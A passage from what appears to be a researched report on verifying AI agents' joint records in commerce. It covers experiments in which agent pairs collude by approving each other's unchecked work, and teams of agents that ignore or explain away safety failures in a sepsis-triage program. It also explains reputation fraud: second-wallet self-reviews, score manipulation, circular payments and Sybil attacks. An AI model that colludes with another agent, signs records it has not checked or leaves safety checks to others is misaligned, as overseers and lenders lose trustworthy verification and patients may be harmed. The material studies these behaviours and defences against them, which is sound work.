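| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
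| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of ten episodes. Pairs needed the reward to start colluding, but not to continue. One Gemini agent noted that strict adherence had led to failure in the past and that there were now no rewards, said it was torn, and accepted. Pairs that had openly agreed to accept were no quicker to return to the rule than pairs that had drifted into accepting.

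The penalty had a more surprising result: most pairs continued to accept without a log for the four episodes Cahyono observed, even though rejecting, as the rule required, was now the better choice however good the partner was. An agent that accepted without a log could expect 10p − 10 points from its verdict, which is never more than zero, while one that rejected could expect 10(1 − p), which is never less than zero. The agents saw the unexplained penalty only as a lower score, so they may not have worked out what caused it. A message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6 Luna and a small one on the other two models. Deposits that agents know about from the start may therefore deter better than fines introduced after the habit has formed.

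Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more readily. The task also matters. In a small trial with GPT-6 Luna on database searches, collusion fell to 1 episode in 25 after the agents learned that the reward had stopped, compared with 56% on code. Stopping the reward without telling the agents had little effect on searches either.

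### New partners and erased memories

A company that discovers the habit might replace one of the agents. Cahyono simulated a replacement by erasing one agent's memory and leaving its partner's intact. With the reward off, the replacement never accepted work without a log, so collusion ended. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts when it ran on GPT-6 Luna, 99% on DeepSeek and 56% on Gemini. Telling the remaining GPT-6 Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference.

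With the reward on, the fresh agent learned to accept too. Cahyono counted collusion as re-formed if both agents accepted in at least two of the next five episodes. This happened in 15 of 30 runs on GPT-6 Luna when one experienced agent remained, and in 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. The figures for Gemini were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded in both cases, because even fresh DeepSeek agents start colluding quickly.

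Bringing in an agent that ran on a different model did not reliably prevent collusion. Collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 for two fresh agents with the same mix of models. Using models from two developers may reduce correlated errors, but an agent that has learned to accept summaries will accept them from any partner.

Whether collusion continues therefore depends largely on what the agents remember. Erasing both agents' memories ended it in every history. When only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts were removed, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of the three models and three removed parts. In a small trial on GPT-6 Luna, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory.

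Erasing the memory of a buyer's agent would also delete what it had learned about prices, past faults and the supplier's reliability. The replacement agents in Cahyono's experiment all started with empty memories, so it does not show what happens when a company upgrades its agent to a new model but keeps the old agent's files.

The most successful remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faulty code in one agent's work. The reviewers had not lost the ability to check. They read the logs and accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases on GPT-6 Luna, 0 of 45 on DeepSeek and 2 of 45 on Gemini. Before blaming a buyer's agent for signing without checking, its owner should find out whether the agent can open the delivered database.

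These results also affect how an auditor should test two signers. Fresh copies of the agents would reject unverified work even if the originals had become used to approving it. The auditor needs to test copies that include the agents' memories, or plant false records in the originals' ordinary work.

### Training agents to withhold approval

Luo and colleagues tried to change the agents themselves. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each. During training, the agents saw the same misleading feedback as before, but a separate score, which they did not see, determined how the training adjusted the model:

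| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting now scores better than accepting, however reliable the partner is. An agent also can't do well by rejecting everything, because a correct verdict based on a complete log scores higher. A program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the text with the original, so the score doesn't depend on another model's opinion.

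The training scores each message, verdict and note separately, according to the verdicts it influenced. It also scores each agent's work on its own task. When Luo and colleagues left out the score for each agent's own task, the agents solved 80.8% of tasks after four rounds of training, compared with 86.7% with that score included.

On ten task sequences not used in training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted each other's work without checking the logs fell from 65.0% before training to 1.0% after it. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. The result held when the rule was reworded, when messages were shorter or longer, and when runs had four more episodes than in training.

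The trained agents still received feedback that they had been wrong, and they received it more often than the untrained agents (164 times versus 50) because they rejected more often. Untrained agents responded to this feedback by writing a note that loosened the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for trained agents. After writing such a note, untrained agents accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for trained agents.

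A joint record needs both signatures, so either agent can prevent it by refusing to sign. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, almost as often as before. The trained agent did so in 8.5%, and both accepted in only 8.5% of episodes. A buyer's agent trained this way could therefore stop most unchecked records even if the supplier's agent were untrained. But the agent's owner chooses the model, and an owner who wanted to sign false records would not choose a trained one.

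Agents that follow the rule can still accept faulty work. Luo and colleagues ran a second version of the game in which the logs could be sent. Their figures imply that the trained agents accepted about 92% of the correct work but also 15 of the 28 faulty pieces, or 54%. The likelihood ratio for their acceptance is about 1.7, up from 1.4 before training. In seven of those 15 cases, the agent had received the complete log and still missed the fault. A lender that knew only that the buyer's agent always insists on seeing the log would overestimate the value of that agent's signature.

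This training suits rules whose evidence a program can recognise, such as "approve the code only after the tests pass". Luo and colleagues exclude rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess, which would include "approve the report only if it is good enough". They trained one model in one game with two agents, and their tests ran for at most ten episodes, so they can't say how the model would behave after two hundred deliveries. The evidence also has to come from a source the agents can't tamper with. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or append-only logs, and receipts from the service that hosts the database could also work.

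### When checking is possible but costs something

A buyer's agent can normally open a delivered file, but doing so takes time and computing power. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied how much agents check when checking uses resources. Four agents must give a four-part password to escape a room, and each knows the solution to only one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another's part, or volunteer the whole password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

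Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen controlled the fourth. Chen measured trust by comparing how often agents checked one another with how often the same model did with no memory of earlier games. When the fourth agent was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less often than without that memory. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4.

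Checking less often was a sensible response. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that hardly cut back on checking, had the worst results. In the games where the fourth agent sometimes failed, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. A buyer may reason the same way. Suppose one delivery in 100 is faulty, and a missed fault costs the buyer $500 in delay before the supplier repairs it free of charge. An inspection then saves $5 on average, so if it costs $20, the buyer does better to sign without one.

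The lender does not share that saving, and the buyer's signature becomes much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent signs for one in 20 false deliveries when it opens the files, which gives a ratio of 20, and signs for every delivery when it doesn't. If it skips only one file in ten, the ratio falls to 6.9. If it cuts its checking by 60% to 85%, like the models in Chen's game, the ratio falls to between 1.6 and 1.2. A long, clean trading history therefore makes the supplier more credible but the buyer's latest signature less informative.

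Unlike many of the agents in Cahyono's experiment, these agents changed their behavior when they discovered failures. After the fourth agent had been right for three games and then failed twice, Claude Opus 4.6 went back up to 2.5 checks per game. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to aim their extra checks at the agent that had failed, while the two Claude models that Chen tested checked every agent more.

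The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable agent. When the two failures were four games apart, it aimed only 24% at that agent, about the 25% expected from an even split among the four parts. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by spacing out its false deliveries. Chen ran only five to ten sequences of games per model in each condition and used simple arithmetic puzzles, so the exact percentages may not carry over to trade.

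Models can check too much as well as too little. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with stated costs and probabilities and calculated the best choice at each step. In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. The test was not worth its price in 32 of these, but six of the seven models regularly bought it, including Claude Sonnet 5, which bought it in 29 of the 32. In the other 42, where a test was worth its price, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it eight times and Qwen3.8 27B five times.

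These scenarios lasted only three decisions, so a habit had little time to form. They also presented the test as a separate option with a price, which seems to make a difference. In seven scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 could learn about a partner only by dividing the work in a way that gave up a small immediate saving, and it never did. When Chu and Huang offered an explicit audit in seven matching scenarios, it bought the audit every time. A buyer could use this tendency by making the inspection a separate step with its own log entry, instead of leaving it implicit in the instruction to sign for good deliveries.

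### Checks that each agent leaves to the others

An agent may also skip a check because it regards it as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the data used in the task, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

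In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Programs built by teams caught fewer sepsis cases than programs built by one agent. The difference was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other Claude models.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in a team were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to a colleague. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which people were slower to help a stranger when others were present. Adjusting for the differences in testing, discovery and repair reduced a single agent's estimated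 advantage, averaged over the five models, from 24 points to 4.

Adding reviewers did not consistently bring the teams back to the level of a single agent. In several versions of the experiment, a reviewer had to approve each part of the program before it counted as finished. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigned reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not consistently close the gap either, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

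The best results came from giving one programmer responsibility for the finished program's safety and permission to change anyone's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Together, these measures brought all five models' programs back to about the single-agent level or above. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the combination was again the most reliable, but for one model it closed only part of the gap. Differences in testing, discovery and repair explained about 16% of the gap on that task, much less than on the first.

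All the agents in these teams ran on Claude models and worked towards the same goals. A buyer has more reason to inspect a supplier's work than one programmer has to inspect another's. But a buyer's agent may assume that the supplier tested the cleaned database, while the supplier's agent counts on the buyer to report any faults. The lender would then have a record that both agents signed honestly, although neither had inspected the database. The companies could prevent this by stating in the record which agent had to open the delivered file and what it had to count.

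## Coordinated feedback and payments in open agent registries

The agents in those experiments worked on tasks that researchers had designed. The nearest evidence from a working market comes from ERC-8004, a public registry where agents advertise their services and other accounts rate them. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all its registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so anyone can see which account posted a rating, but not who owns the account.

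### A ban on self-review that a second wallet defeats

ERC-8004 started on Ethereum in January 2026 and within days reached BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two networks with lower fees. By May it listed 173,473 agents across the three networks. Most entries were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that named at least one service.

A rating consists of a score and optional labels, such as "uptime". The reviewer signs it with the key to a wallet, which is an account on the blockchain. The registry's software rejects the rating if the wallet belongs to the agent's registered owner or to an operator the owner has authorised. Because the software checks only the wallet, a supplier that wants to praise its own agent can create a second one, send it a few cents for fees and post the rating from there. The supplier doesn't have to show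 that the second wallet ever bought anything.

### Reviewers with a common funder

A new wallet normally needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, and an owner who creates fifty wallets often funds them all from one source. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced the first money each reviewer's wallet received. They grouped reviewers whose first funding led back to the same wallet, directly or through another reviewer, and combined the evidence from all three networks. They flagged the reviewers in these groups as coordinated and recalculated every agent's score without them.

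| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

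Accounts with the same funder may have different owners. Two strangers who withdraw their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange may receive them from the same exchange wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that may serve many unrelated users, but they do not mention excluding exchanges. A company that supplies wallets for its customers' agents would also look like a single funder with many accounts. The true rates of coordination could therefore be well below those in the table, and the study gives no error rate for the test.

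The reviewers' behavior supports the finding in some cases. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Eighty independent customers would be very unlikely to behave this way. The test can also miss groups like this one because it ignores funding from smart contracts.

Coordinated reviewers did not always inflate scores. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reviewers' ratings from agents that also had unflagged ones, the median change in score was −11 points on Ethereum and about +9 on BSC. A single group of 20 reviewers wrote about three-quarters of all ratings on BSC, and 73% of its scores were exactly 70. A company that tests agents automatically from several wallets might produce the same pattern. The test for coordination links reviewers to each other, not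 to the owners of the agents they rated, so it can't show how many of the ratings were self-reviews.

Only the reviewer signs this feedback, so the study is better evidence about common control than about joint signing. It suggests that people will run many identities when an extra one costs almost nothing, but it does not show how often two separate companies sign a false record together. Also requiring the rated agent's signature would not stop owners from reviewing their own agents, because they already hold the keys. It would stop strangers from posting false bad ratings, but would also let an agent block an honest complaint by refusing to sign.

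### What it costs to change a score

The registry's software can average the ratings from any list of reviewers. It accepts scores as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating v brings the average to a target t when:

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

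Capping scores at 100 would prevent this attack, but an owner could still post several ratings of 100. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more at 100 to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. Because many agents have few ratings, the median agent needs only one more, so the costs in the table are the fee for a single rating. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times that fee.

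The ERC-8004 specification warns that an average over all reviewers is open to this kind of manipulation. It relies on users to choose which reviewers to count, and on other services to help by rating the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist.

### Ratings that cite a payment

A reviewer may attach proof that it paid for something, but the registry neither requires nor checks this. Only 770 ratings on Base, two on Ethereum and none on BSC had such a proof. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a payment proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence of any dealings. If the flags are right, a payment proof was almost no evidence that the reviewer was independent (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

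Many of the proofs referred to real payments. On Base, 669 ratings cited a payment made in the form used by x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay a website for each request for data or computing. All but one of those payments went into a shared escrow account, which holds a customer's money until the job is finished. A payment into escrow doesn't show which agent eventually received the money, so it can't confirm that the reviewer paid the agent it rated.

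Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made any x402 payment during the study period. The rest had no x402 purchase behind their ratings, though they might have paid by some other method.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that software can verify. A verified payment would be harder to invent than a rating. But an owner with two wallets can make a real payment from one to the other and keep the money.

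### Payments that return to the payer

Coordinated payments happen on a large scale in x402. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, made between September 2025 and June 2026 and worth $44.1 million in total. The payer signs an authorisation, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the fee. The payer can therefore send the same money back and forth millions of times at almost no cost. Public rankings that count completed payments give it a reason to do so.

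Ling and colleagues asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets:

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| To another wallet in a linked group that was not completely closed | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| To a wallet outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

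They call only the first category fictitious. Almost all the payments in it, by number, went from a wallet to itself, and three wallets made more than 27 million of those payments in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds. Their first money came from two different exchanges, so a test for a common first funder would have linked at most two of them.

The largest linked group is an example of the second category. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and these wallets made 31.6 million payments to one receiving wallet, averaging just over one cent each. The receiving wallet took in $415,765 and returned $408,848 to the funder. As with Kubient and its customers, every payment really happened, and a lender could have seen the problem only by following the money after it arrived.

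Ling and colleagues interpret common funding more cautiously than the ERC-8004 study does. They kept exchange wallets from joining unrelated users into one group, and they do not treat a shared funder as proof of a single owner. Some of the linked groups may be platforms that move customers' money between internal accounts. When they counted only groups with at least two independent signs of a link, the first two categories together still made up 72% of payments, compared with 85% in the table.

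This is strong evidence that wallets pay themselves and that money circulates within linked groups. It does not prove that the owners meant to deceive anyone, because the blockchain does not record whether a service was delivered. The amount of genuine trade is also very uncertain. Only $187,861 could be shown to have gone from payers outside a linked group to services in the main public catalogue, but up to $20.3 million could not be proven fictitious.

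### What a graph of signed records can reveal

Ling and colleagues found these patterns by treating the payments as a graph, with each wallet as a point and each payment as a line between two points. A lender could build a similar graph from joint records, with agents as the points and signed jobs as the lines. The lender might then notice that the buyer and supplier trade only with each other, or that equal amounts pass from company to company in a circle.

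Overlap between sellers' customers is another clue. Customers in an ordinary market often buy from several sellers, but among the 40 busiest receiving wallets in the x402 data, the typical pair had no payers in common. Payment timing can also reveal a group. In one linked group, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. Payments by human customers follow a daily rhythm, and this rhythm was much stronger among payers of catalogued services than among wallets in linked groups.

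A lender can use these patterns to decide what to investigate, but they don't prove fraud. A genuine company that sells data to thousands of agents would also be the center of a star, with many payments coming in and few going back to its customers. An agent may pay at exact intervals because its owner needs a report every hour.

The graph can also correct for a caller that produces most of the receipts about a tool. xkumakichi warns that such a caller's faults, biases or hostility will carry over into the tool's score. The problem was first noticed in the public data from xkumakichi's own XAIP software. Suppose one caller has a bad network connection and makes 900 of the 1,000 recorded calls to a cleaning tool, of which 540 succeed. Ten other callers make ten calls each, and 98 of those 100 succeed. The tool's overall success rate is 63.8%, although it works well for everyone else.

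xkumakichi recommends recording which distinct callers contributed to each statistic. If the marketplace gave every caller equal weight, the tool's score would rise to 94.5%. But equal weight per caller rewards anyone who creates more callers. A supplier with a bad tool could add a thousand identities that each report one perfect job, and they would swamp the eleven real customers.

### Why no symmetric score can resist fake identities

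Sybil identities are accounts that look separate but have one owner. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation score can resist them. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between agents, not on who the agents are. Examples include average ratings and PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

In a copying attack, an attacker creates a fake twin of every agent in the market and reproduces all the real agents' links among the twins. The graph then has two identical halves. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of links, so the fake twin of the best-rated agent ties with the original. A more elaborate symmetric formula doesn't help, because both halves contain the same information.

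Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to a graph at one moment. A transparency log would help against a hurried attacker by showing that the fake half of the graph is newer, but a patient attacker could build that half early and wait.

Joint records alone don't solve this problem, because the attacker holds the keys to all the twins and can sign both sides of every record between them. Mih ranks joint records as the best evidence for reputation, but using them that way requires a score that doesn't treat all signers alike.

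### Scores that start from a trusted party

Cheng and Friedman also described scores that can resist fake identities under certain conditions. These scores measure how much trust can flow to an agent from a starting point, such as an accounting firm the lender already knows. Each link has a capacity, which might reflect the value of past dealings. A path can carry only as much as the link with the smallest capacity, and the agent's score is the total across separate paths. If the accounting firm's link to one of the supplier's customers has a capacity of 20, and that customer's link to the supplier has a capacity of 12, the path carries 12. A separate path that carries 8 would bring the supplier's score to 20.

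Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 fake identities, and each gives all the others a rating of 100. There are 999,000 ratings, and every identity has a perfect average. But the links from the accounting firm to the whole group add up to only 5. All trust has to cross those links, so none of the fake identities can score more than 5, however highly they rate one another and however many more the attacker adds.

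On ERC-8004, a fake identity can attach itself to any agent by rating it, but in a graph of joint records, it can link itself to an honest company only if that company's agent signs. The number of these links limits the attacker, so a second signature can have value even though signatures between the fake identities have none. A buyer's agent that signs without checking would weaken this protection by giving links to anyone who asks.

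*TrustChain* (Otte, de Vos and Pouwelse, 2020) combined a tamper-proof structure for transaction records with NetFlow, a flow-based score that limits how much trust can pass through each agent as well as along each link. The record format does not require any particular score, and *Trustchain protocol* (Pouwelse, 2018) left trust calculations out of the specification. Post, Shah and Mislove applied the flow method to online marketplaces in Bazaar, which builds its links from successful past transactions.

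The limit of 5 applies to each fake identity separately. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the identities' combined score can still grow without limit. Suppose the lender advances up to $8,000 for each unit of trust. One fake supplier with a score of 5 could obtain $40,000, and all 1,000 could obtain $40 million if the lender scored them separately.

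The lender can close this gap by calculating the flow to all applicants together. The 1,000 identities then share the same 5 units, and their total advance is at most $40,000. The lender could also deduct each advance from the links it relied on until a buyer repays it, so that a second fake supplier could not use the same trust a week later.

Stannat and colleagues also note that NetFlow is poor at distinguishing agents that contribute from those that only take. A score that is hard to manipulate may still provide little information about the quality of a supplier's work.

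### Where flow-based scores fail

A lender new to the market may not know an agent it can trust as a starting point. It could rely on a bank or an authority that certifies companies, but the result would be only as good as that choice. *The Sybil Attack* argues that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Starting from a trusted party also disadvantages honest newcomers, because a genuine supplier with no customers the lender can reach scores zero, the same as an isolated fake.

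Real firms that collude are a harder problem. CMS Energy and its partners in the round-trip trades were established companies with real businesses. They would have had high flow-based scores, because these scores measure how well connected a company is, not whether its latest record is true. A small fraudster can also earn trust by doing $40,000 of genuine work at a fair price. It gains strong links without losing money and can use them later to support a false invoice. The score limits what a fraudster can gain by inventing customers, but the fraudster can still profit by cheating real ones.

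Companies may also refuse to reveal the graph. XAIP receipts identify both agents, so a collection of them could reveal a supplier's customers and how often they buy. Ling and colleagues could follow the x402 money only because the blockchain made every payment public. If the supplier chooses which joint records the lender sees, it can show its sales to the buyer and leave out the matching purchases. A confidential scoring service could examine the records without publishing them, but the lender would have to trust that the service had received them all.
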